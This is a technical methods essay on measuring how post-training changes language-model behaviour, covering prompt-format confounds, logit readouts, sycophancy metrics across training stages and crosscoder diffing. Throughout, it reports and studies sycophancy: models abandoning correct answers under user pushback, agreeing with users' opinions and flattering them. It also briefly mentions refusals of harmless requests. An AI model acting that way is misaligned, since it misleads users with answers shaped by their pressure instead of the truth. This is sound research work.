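In native formats, post-training appears to reduce claims of experience from 5.5% to 1%, but in plain text the instruct models make these claims almost three times as often as the base models. Disclaimers increase by 41 points in native formats and 24 in plain text. The 17-point difference appears when the instruct models receive the template.

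The template only has such an effect once post-training has taught the model how to behave after those markers, so the 24 and 17 points can't be attributed separately to the weights and the format. Maczan also didn't run the base models with the template, so the results can't show how much of the template's effect depends on post-training.

### Crossing model with format

The better design is to run both models in both formats. Suppose that a researcher does this for flattery and gets these results:

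| Invented figures: flattering replies | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 5% |
| Post-trained model | 35% | 60% |
| Difference | +15 points | +55 points |

A researcher who used only the template would report an increase of 55 points, and one who used only plain text would report 15. With native formats, the difference would be 60 − 20 = 40 points. All three figures are correct for the comparison they describe. The 40-point gap between the two columns is an interaction, like the one between pretraining and post-training, except that here the second factor is the prompt format. (It equals the native-format difference only by coincidence.)

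Both columns show an increase, so the researcher can be fairly confident that post-training raised flattery, but should state the format when reporting the size of the increase. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a similar result for how closely Qwen2.5 models' preferences matched a reference ordering, both in plain text and with the template. The instruct model matched the ordering better than its base model at every size and in both formats, but the average margin for the 3B and 7B instruct models was much larger with the template.

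*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides all four cells for two pairs of models. Each model attempted the 500 competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500, always choosing its most likely next token.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% |
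| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |

The template barely affects the instruct models, but it lowers the base models' accuracy by 28 and 22 points. Post-training therefore seems to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 32 points with the template, but by only 5 in plain text. For the Math version, the increases are 32 and 11 points. The pattern is similar when Wu and colleagues average over 16 sampled answers per problem, so it doesn't depend on one way of choosing tokens.

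Scoring the base model only with the template can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. If the training curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts from the template score of about 51%, a rise to 72% looks like a large improvement in mathematics. But the base model already scored 72% when given the questions in plain text. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the format, and that the plain-text score itself partly reflects memorized test problems. The graph of the training curve should therefore include the base model's plain-text score.

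Plain text isn't always the better format, though. On MinervaMath, another set of mathematics problems, the template lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 8.1% but raised its instruct version's from 18.0% to 23.5%. The effect of post-training was therefore about 5 points in plain text, 15 with the template and 11 with each model in its native format. Llama 3.1 8B has no official template for its base model, so one of the four combinations of model and format is missing. In plain text, that base model scored 1.6% on MATH-500, compared with 43.6% for the instruct version. A researcher should try other plain-text prompts before attributing all 42 points to post-training, because the base model may not have responded to a bare problem by trying to solve it.

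### Using examples to get an answer

Few-shot prompting can make the task clearer to a base model by putting several sample questions and answers before the real question. If both models receive the same examples in the same layout, the prompt stays constant and neither model needs the template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest this as a cleaner version of their own comparison, but they did not run it.

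In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to software agents, which work on a task by running commands and reading the results. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. They gave the base model each attempt as a log to continue, with headings for the model's reasoning and tags around its commands. The log began with three steps from another model's attempt at the same task. If the base model repeated a command or tried to submit without editing any code, it received one hint.

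With this setup, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 fixed 34% and 38% of the bugs. Their post-trained versions fixed 49% and 74%, but they ran in a standard agent program without these adaptations. The researchers therefore call the comparison descriptive, not a controlled estimate of the effect of post-training.

Their tests of the format show why this caution is necessary. On a sample of 100 tasks, the Qwen base model fixed 4% of the bugs when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it was in the format they chose. The 29-point difference from format alone is almost twice the 15-point gap between the Qwen base and post-trained models. A researcher who had tested the base model only in JSON would have concluded that post-training created nearly all of the post-trained model's ability to fix bugs.

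Another option is to fine-tune the base model briefly until it can use the format. Qin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. The models' ranking did not change, but Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 7% to 20%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose only from 34% to 37%. Fine-tuning makes the interface fairer but also changes the weights, so the control is a lightly post-trained model rather than the base model.

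### When the prompt teaches the behavior

Examples can also produce the behavior being tested. If they show an assistant praising a user's weak essay, the base model will probably praise the next one. The researcher may then conclude that the base model already flattered people and that post-training added little, even though the flattery came from the examples.

System prompts carry the same risk. For example, Pythia 12B refused every harmful request when a system prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. If a post-trained version refused 90% of them, post-training would seem to have reduced refusals. Pythia's result shows that it can portray an assistant that refuses, but not how often it refuses without the description.

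The software study faced this problem too. The Qwen base model fixed 24% of the bugs in the sample with no example steps and 33% with three. Some of the 9 points probably came from showing the model how the log works, but the steps also included exploration of the relevant code that the model would otherwise have had to do itself. Qin, Huang and colleagues stopped at three because longer examples began to reveal parts of the correct fix. They also tried a second set of examples from a different model, which changed the scores by no more than 3 points, suggesting that it mattered little which model wrote the examples. But both sets came from instruction-tuned models, so the test can't rule out that the base models were copying habits that such models share.

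One of the hints reminds the base model to edit a source file before submitting, but the study also compares how often base and post-trained models make valid edits and submit empty fixes. Qwen's base model submitted an empty fix in 23% of attempts, and its post-trained version in 13%. Without the reminder, the base model's rate would probably have been higher, so the comparison may understate how much post-training reduces empty fixes.

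How much the prompt can fairly help the base model depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a base model can solve a problem, it is reasonable to use the best prompt available, as long as it doesn't contain the solution. But for a tendency such as flattery, choosing the prompt that produces the most flattery would be misleading, because a suitable prompt can get a base model to do almost anything.

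For tendencies, the examples should show the format but not the trait. Unit conversions would work for a study of flattery, since they offer little opportunity for it. A researcher can also test each model twice, once with warm example answers and once with blunt ones. If the base model flatters in 50% of replies after the warm examples and 5% after the blunt ones, its rate mostly reflects imitation. Reporting the whole range would then be better than picking one number. Results with no examples belong in the same table, even if many of the base model's replies are unusable.

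### Reading the answer from the logits

If the question has a fixed set of answers, the researcher can end the prompt just before the answer and compare the logits of the possible next tokens, such as "A" and "B", instead of having the model write a reply. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) scores 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by taking the answer letter with the highest logit. This method gives every model the same options and avoids rambling or unfinished replies. Comparing the logits also reveals changes too small to alter the model's first choice.

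Comparing the probabilities of the allowed answers always produces an answer, even if the model was unlikely to give any of them. Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 3%, "B" 1% and everything else 96%. A is three times as likely as B, but the model would almost always have written something else. Researchers should therefore report the total probability of the allowed answers alongside the preference between them. They should also swap the order of the options, since a model may favor the letter A regardless of which option it labels.

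Reading logits doesn't remove the effect of the template either, because the model still processes the template as part of the prompt. In a separate test with 200 mathematics questions, *Programs-of-Layers* kept the wording and the single worked example the same and found that adding the template lowered the accuracy of all six models. Many traits also can't be fully measured by a single-letter answer. A model that picks the honest option in a multiple-choice question may still flatter the user in a longer reply.

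### Reporting replies that aren't answers

Some base-model outputs will be unusable in any format. Counting them as "no flattery" treats a failure to answer as evidence that the trait is absent. In the invented table above, the base model flattered 5% of the time under the chat template. Suppose that of 100 replies, 5 were flattering, 25 were coherent but not flattering, and 70 were gibberish. Among the coherent replies, 5 out of 30, or 17%, were flattering, which is close to the 20% in plain text. Most of the template's apparent effect on the base model would then come from counting gibberish as "no flattery".

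The report should give all three counts for every combination of model and format. The 17% is useful but not conclusive, because the prompts that got usable replies from the base model may not be typical. A more cautious researcher would also calculate the lowest and highest possible rates, which are 5% if none of the 70 unusable replies would have been flattering and 75% if all of them would have been. A range that wide means the experiment barely measured flattery for that combination, and the researcher should change the format instead of interpreting the 5%.

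Recording why a reply was unusable also helps, because some causes are easy to fix. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested how well Llama 3 answered questions with either no documents or 14 documents in the prompt. Without a template, adding the documents seemed to raise accuracy from 15% to 68%. With a template, it seemed to lower accuracy from 68% to 35%. Many of the wrong answers had reached the length limit before the model got to the answer. When the researchers kept the template and raised the limit, accuracy was 78% without documents and 81% with them.

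Automatic checks can miss incoherent text. Common rules flag replies that are very short or that repeat one word many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these rules flagged none of 96 replies from a Qwen model whose activations they had altered. Yet only 12 of those replies passed a stricter test that required a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, whereas 89 of 96 replies passed it before the model was altered. A base model that keeps repeating its own phrases could also pass the simpler rules. Someone should therefore read a random sample of replies from every cell, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one, and apply the same definition of an unusable answer to both models.

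## Measuring a change in behavior, with sycophancy as the worked case

After giving both models a fair version of the question, the researcher has to turn their replies into a measurement. Sycophancy shows how much depends on this step, because several groups have measured it in the same open models and traced it variously to pretraining, instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers) and preference optimization. The word covers flattery in general, but most of these studies measure how often a model gives up a right answer because the user suggests otherwise.

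### Where researchers have placed the origin

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from to 2022. That year, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user's stated opinions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward replies that people rate highly, neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM and reported that instruction tuning increased it. But the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models that year and found little or no sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which replies people preferred, and preference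 training became the usual explanation for sycophancy.

By 2026 researchers had many more open checkpoints, but they still disagreed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of five models on identical multiple-choice prompts. Some prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a user's guess at the answer. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested letter with it. Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as an instruct model. In four of the five families, the base model's count was less than 4% of the instruct model's.

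These are raw counts, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to switch. But that can't explain the whole difference. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues calculated the switching rate among questions the model could answer without the cue, and it rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. They concluded that post-training largely shapes the susceptibility. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model switched more often than its instruct version (5,580 times against about 3,680). This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier instruct models to filter and write some of the pretraining data, but comparing the two checkpoints can't test that explanation.

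Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point to a later stage. They took 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B gave up 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Much of the increase came from which models wrote the preference data. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When challenged, the larger model gave up its answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

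In Tülu 3 8B, the sycophancy rate fell slightly at the DPO stage with the official data, and more than doubled when Blank and colleagues substituted responses from the two Qwen models. This is strong evidence that the preference data caused the difference, because the starting checkpoint and the prompts stayed the same. The drop with the official data means that preference optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy. Blank and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't show how much of the behavior existed before post-training.

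One result in this dispute probably doesn't come from base models, though Yao and colleagues cite it as if it does. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers when the user expressed doubt. "Base" in the paper's tables means the model before the researchers altered its activations, and the sample replies include "You are correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds like a chat model.

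### Gap, push and flip

All these studies count changed answers. Yao and colleagues argue that such a count mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how strongly the model already favored its original answer. To separate the two effects, they give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without one added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B," and read the probability of each option's letter just before the model answers.

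Let â be the model's answer without the suggestion, x the option that the suggestion names, p₀ the probabilities without the suggestion and p those with it. Then:

gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x)

gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

The first gap measures firmness as the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one. The second gap is the lead that remains after suggestion s, and the push is how much the suggestion reduced the lead. All three are in natural log-odds, so each gap equals the difference between the two letters' logits, and the push equals the reduction in that difference.

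A flip occurs when the suggested option, x, becomes the model's top answer. This requires x to be at least as probable as â, so gap(s) must be zero or negative, and the push, which is gap₀ minus gap(s), must be at least as large as gap₀. A push that large doesn't always cause a flip, because a third option may be more probable than both.

Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1.5. If the gap in favor of the model's original answer was 1.0, it becomes −0.5 and the answer flips. The odds in favor of the original answer fall from 2.7:1 to about 1:1.6. If the gap was 5.0, it shrinks to 3.5 and the answer stays the same, although the odds fall from 148:1 to 33:1. The suggestion had the same influence in both cases, but a flip rate counts only the first.

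If post-training makes a model firmer, its flip rate can therefore fall even when users influence it just as much, or more:

| Invented figures, 100 questions | Held by 1.0 | Held by 5.0 | Push | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Post-trained model, same push | 10 | 90 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Post-trained model, double the push | 10 | 90 | 3.0 | 10% |

Real models become much firmer after post-training. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on four sets of questions. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the datasets, and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans,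 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families. According to Yao and colleagues, it also found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer, not harder to move.

To compare a base model and its descendant at equal firmness, Yao and colleagues took the questions each model answered correctly on its own, sorted them into fifths by gap₀, and plotted each fifth's flip rate against its median gap. Within a model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three from the loosest fifth to the firmest, while the gap grew several-fold. Most of the variation in flip rates therefore came from firmness.

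This method works only where the two models' gaps overlap. If nearly all of the post-trained model's answers are firmer than the base model's firmest ones, few answers can be matched. The questions at a given gap may also differ between the two models, so matching on firmness doesn't equalize difficulty or subject.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim and how strongly. In some prompts a professor named an answer, and in others the claim came from the user or from a stranger who is almost always wrong. For each model, they ranked the sentences making the claim by how much they moved the model on average, then examined ten comparisons, such as whether the professor moved the model more than the unreliable stranger. The comparison came out the same way for the base model and the released model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases (ten comparisons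 for each of five pairs of models on four datasets).

The 200 cases aren't independent, because the same sentences recur in every dataset and the Llama base model belongs to two of the pairs. But the agreement is still good evidence that the order comes from pretraining. It is weaker evidence of how much the base models defer. A sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had roughly the same effect as a bare mention, and the professor's or the user's claim had an effect about one logit larger. Much of the apparent deference was therefore a tendency to favor a letter that had just appeared.

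After post-training, attributing a mention to the professor or the user added two to four logits over a bare mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, the added effect stayed close to its level in the base model. Post-training therefore strengthened an existing tendency toward this kind of sycophancy in some model families and left it nearly unchanged in others.

Yao and colleagues ran these tests in plain text and in the chat template. In the base models, the template changed each sentence's average push by at most 1.3 logits, although it changed the sentences' ranking considerably in Qwen2.5. The template accounted for part of the extra firmness in two instruct models. Mistral's typical lead, for instance, was 5 to 8 logits in plain text and 14 to 16 in the template.

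Model size made less difference than post-training. Base models from 7 to 72 billion parameters had typical leads of 2 to 5 logits, and in plain text the 70B Llama base model was less firm than the 8B instruct model (3.5 against 5.0). The push didn't shrink in larger models.

None of this fully explains why Gupta and colleagues saw so few flips in base models. Yao and colleagues suggest that flip rates reflect what post-training added, while push reflects what was there before. But greater firmness should make post-trained models flip less than base models. They did in Yao and colleagues' single-turn tests, but Gupta and colleagues found that they flipped far more. The two studies share four of their five base models, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Gupta and colleagues used seven kinds of cue, including mislabeled examples and a faked earlier answer. The mix of cues can't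 be the whole reason, though, because the Llama base model flipped only 11 times across all of them. A direct way to find the cause would be to run both sets of prompts on one base model and report the gap and push for each set.

### Giving way in conversation

The second behavior Yao and colleagues measured was giving up an answer after stating it. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The user suggested no alternative, so the researchers could not calculate a push toward one. They instead counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer, again at equal firmness.

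The base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their answers. When answers were grouped into fifths by how firmly the model held them, the base models abandoned almost none in the firmest fifth and no more than 20% in any other, except the two loosest fifths for Qwen2.5. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6% to 52% of those in the firmest fifth. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at each post-training stage.

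The result for base models rests on those three. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so Yao and colleagues excluded it from this test. They also used the chat template for every model here, and the base models may not handle that format well. The base models were less steady on one dataset whose questions have only two options.

When the user's second message named a wrong answer, the post-trained models followed it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Firmness often no longer made a difference, and the OLMo 2 models flipped on every question in their firmest fifth. But Qwen2.5's instruct model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did. Not all the base models resisted a named alternative, and Llama 3.1's flipped on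 about half of its answers however firmly it had held them.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and that giving way in conversation comes from post-training. Their evidence covers two-turn exchanges about multiple-choice questions, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They read each answer from a single token, which nearly always matched the letter the model went on to write, but a longer reply, or one with reasoning first, might end differently. The results for larger models cover only the gap and push, not giving way in conversation.

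### Studies that found it in base models

Two other studies from autumn 2026 found that base models do give way in conversation. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They showed each model a short moral story and supplied the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again.

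The neutral remark is needed as a control because models also change their answers without pressure. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of abandoning the planted verdict after the neutral remark was already 46%. A study without this control might count all of that as sycophancy. Huang and Cai subtract the rate after the neutral remark, and the finished Olmo 3 base model was still 54 percentage points more likely to abandon a verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made the neutral remark.

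In most of the lineages, models gave way to opposing opinions before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, which introduces instruction data. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. The effect typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the final model.

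These results partly agree with Yao and colleagues'. A stated opinion is closer to a named alternative than to a bare objection, and Llama 3.1's base model also changed its answers when given named alternatives. But Huang and Cai also found base models that changed their verdicts after bare challenges. Their questions have only two possible verdicts, so doubting one implies the other, and Yao and colleagues' base models were also less steady on the two-option dataset. A model may also give up a verdict that someone else wrote more readily than one it chose itself. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the claim that post-training creates this behavior is safest for bare objections to a model's own answer when there are several alternatives.

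*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table gives the range across the three families.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer after rebuttals | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
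| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise (average of these measures) | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

All three final models were less sycophantic than their base models on the first test and more sycophantic on the other two. Someone who ran only one test could therefore report that post-training reduces sycophancy or that it increases it, depending on the test. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is not the main cause, because SFT checkpoints already reached at least 85% of the final model's score in every case.

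The high base rates on the first test call for some caution. The rebuttals escalated from a simple objection to one with a justification and a citation, so they put more pressure on the model than "Are you sure?" does. The models also wrote free-form answers, which another model graded. Yang and colleagues removed malformed replies but don't report a neutral follow-up, so some of the lost answers may reflect instability unrelated to the user's view.

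The choice of control also matters. SmolLM3's sycophancy rate on the first test was 66% in the base model, 24.5% after midtraining and 53% after SFT. The SFT model was about 13 points less sycophantic than the base model but about 29 points more sycophantic than the midtrained checkpoint it was trained from.

Studies that agree on the direction of a change can report very different sizes. Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B from 12% to 32%, while Yang and colleagues found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues had selected questions that all their models answered correctly, which probably favored answers the models were unlikely to change and lowered the starting rate.

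### Similar averages, different questions

A model's average can also stay the same while the questions on which it gives way change. Huang and Cai recorded how much each model gave way under pressure on each of 240 moral stories and tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict the final model's pattern. They first removed what could be predicted from the model's answers without pressure. After that adjustment, base models predicted almost nothing about which stories would sway the models trained from them, with a median score of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction.

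The pattern mostly formed during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different model trained from the same Llama base removed only 19%. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user gave an opposing opinion, Hermes 3's chance of abandoning the planted verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while that of Meta's instruct model rose only from 49% to 60%, although both were trained from Llama 3.1 8B.

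The main exceptions were Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Their base model predicted 33% to 94% of the remaining pattern. So, depending on the post-training recipe, a base model can be a good guide to how much its descendant gives way without reliably showing which questions it gives way on. An auditor looking for a released model's weak points would do better with the checkpoint just before it. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions that Huang and Cai picked out with the DPO checkpoint were also among the final model's most sensitive, compared with 50% for a model from another post-training route.

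### The attention heads that carry an opinion

Evidence from inside the models supports treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, from September 2026, uses questions that a model answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's answer. They then replaced one attention head's output in the run with the user's answer with its output from the run without it, and measured what fraction of the shift toward the wrong answer this reversed.

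Some heads matter only because they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. To identify these, the researchers also swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so that the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason. Heads in later layers affected the answer in both experiments, while a group in earlier layers affected it only when an opinion was added. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on these questions.

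The Llama base model already had both groups of heads. It shared seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads with the instruct model. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.118 and 0.117), so post-training seems not to have changed answer retrieval. Only the early heads, which carry the opinion, showed the more than twofold increase noted earlier.

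The measure is a fraction of the total shift, however, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the opinion moved the instruct model twice as far. These heads may instead account for more of a similar total, which would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that the push changed little in Llama 3.1. The comparison also used a bare assertion ("The answer is (B)") instead of a user's opinion, because "I believe" depends on a dialogue format that the base model hasn't learned.

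The model used mostly different heads when the user objected without naming an alternative. When the user named one in a second message, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the original prompt contained an opinion. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The researchers didn't look for these heads in the base model, so it remains unknown whether post-training created them or strengthened existing ones.

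### Applying this to other behaviors

Many trait names, like "sycophancy", cover several behaviors, so the first step is to split the trait into behaviors that a researcher can measure separately. "Refusal", for instance, could mean declining a harmful request, declining a harmless one that contains an alarming word, or continuing to decline after the user explains the purpose. Post-training might increase the first, reduce the second and leave the third unchanged. A single refusal rate would average these effects, weighted by how many prompts of each kind the test contained.

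The next step is to find a matched baseline. If the behavior is a choice between fixed answers, the researcher can report the gap and push alongside the flip rate, and compare models where their gaps overlap. Open-ended behavior such as praise can't be measured from a single token, but the researcher can use paired prompts instead. Both models could grade the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The difference between the two grades measures flattery more directly than the grade itself, because one model may give everyone higher grades. If a model already gives strangers nearly full marks, it can't raise the user's grade much, so the comparison should use essays that both models grade similarly when a stranger wrote them.

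For a conversation, the equivalent control is a neutral second message. Suppose a base model abandons 40% of its answers after a neutral message and 50% after an objection, while the post-trained model abandons 5% and 35%. The raw rate after an objection falls by 15 points, but the effect of the objection triples, from 10 points to 30. A developer trying to find out what post-training taught the model needs to know the change in effect, though a user who wants stable answers may care more about the raw rate.

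## Comparing internal features with crosscoders

Running two models on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a difference that is hard to interpret. At each token, Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream, and no single one stands for refusal or for France. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover those directions. It describes each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept.

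The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues learns one dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to work out which latents correspond between two separately trained dictionaries. Most of what is known about the crosscoder's reliability comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

### One code, two reconstructions

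Both models read the same text. At each token x, let b(x) be the base model's activation at a chosen layer and c(x) the chat model's activation at the same layer. The encoder combines them into one number for each latent j:

fⱼ(x) = ReLU(pⱼ · b(x) + qⱼ · c(x) + kⱼ)

The directions pⱼ and qⱼ and the constant kⱼ are learned. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most latents are off at any given token. Two decoders then use the same list of numbers to rebuild the two activations:

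b(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) uⱼ + constant

c(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) vⱼ + constant

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are latent j's decoder directions for the base model and the chat model. If a refusal latent has a value fⱼ of 4, it adds 4uⱼ to the reconstruction of the base model's activation and 4vⱼ to the reconstruction of the chat model's. The reconstruction error is the part of each activation that the sum doesn't capture. Because the two models share fⱼ, a latent is active for both or for neither, and only its decoder directions can differ between them.

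Training minimizes the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse, known as the L1 penalty:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length, or norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula adds the two norms separately, so if vⱼ has a norm of 1, giving uⱼ a norm of 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two directions joined into one long vector, that norm would rise only from 1 to about 1.005. The separate sum therefore pushes the crosscoder much more strongly to drop a weak direction altogether. Lindsey and colleagues chose it partly because it helps to reveal features specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version doesn't produce such features.

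### The chat-only label

If only the chat model uses a concept, the base decoder has no need for it and uⱼ should shrink toward zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖)]

A latent with a base norm of 0.1 and a chat norm of 1.0 scores ½ (1 + 0.9/1.0) = 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if 0.1 or less, so this one is chat-only.

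The name is slightly stronger than the definition, since a score of 0.9 allows the base direction to be up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. Some such cutoff is necessary because a direction's norm in a standard crosscoder is practically never exactly zero, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out.

Early results looked promising. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand specific to the chat model, a similar number specific to the base model, and the rest shared. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, from the group that did the refusal study, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

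Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is about double that of a model-specific latent. A model-specific latent therefore has to respond to more contexts to provide the same benefit. In their simulations with artificial data, model-specific latents became unusually active when the dictionary had about as many latents as there were concepts in the data, but not when it had many more.

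### Two ways the label can be false

A crowded dictionary makes chat-only latents hard to interpret. More seriously, Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can cause a latent to be labeled chat-only even when both models use the concept it represents.

They call one form of this Complete Shrinkage. It happens when a concept contributes less to the base model's activations than to the chat model's. In an invented example, the concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, in the same direction. The latent's value is fixed at 1, and λ is 0.6. For each model, the crosscoder picks the decoder norm d that minimizes

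(strength − d)² + 0.6d

The best norm is the true strength minus 0.3, or zero if that would be negative, so the chat norm is 0.7 and the base norm is zero. The true strengths would have given a relative norm difference of 0.85, which is too low for the chat-only label, but the crosscoder's norms give 1.0. The base model still uses the concept, but its contribution is in the reconstruction error, where someone reading the dictionary won't see it.

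The other form is Latent Decoupling, in which other latents carry the concept in the base model. Suppose that both models represent a concept with the same direction and equal strength. It is active in both on 90 passages, in the chat model alone on another 10, and in the base model alone on 10 more. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for the 90 passages and one for each set of 10. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent for the chat model's 100 passages and a base-only latent for the base model's 100. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If each active direction costs one unit, they also incur the same penalty:

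| Invented figures | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 90 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Times a latent is active | 90 + 10 + 10 = 110 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

The penalty does not favor the accurate version, and the inaccurate version uses one fewer dictionary entry. The inaccurate version's "chat-only" latent is wrong on 90 of the 100 passages where it is active.

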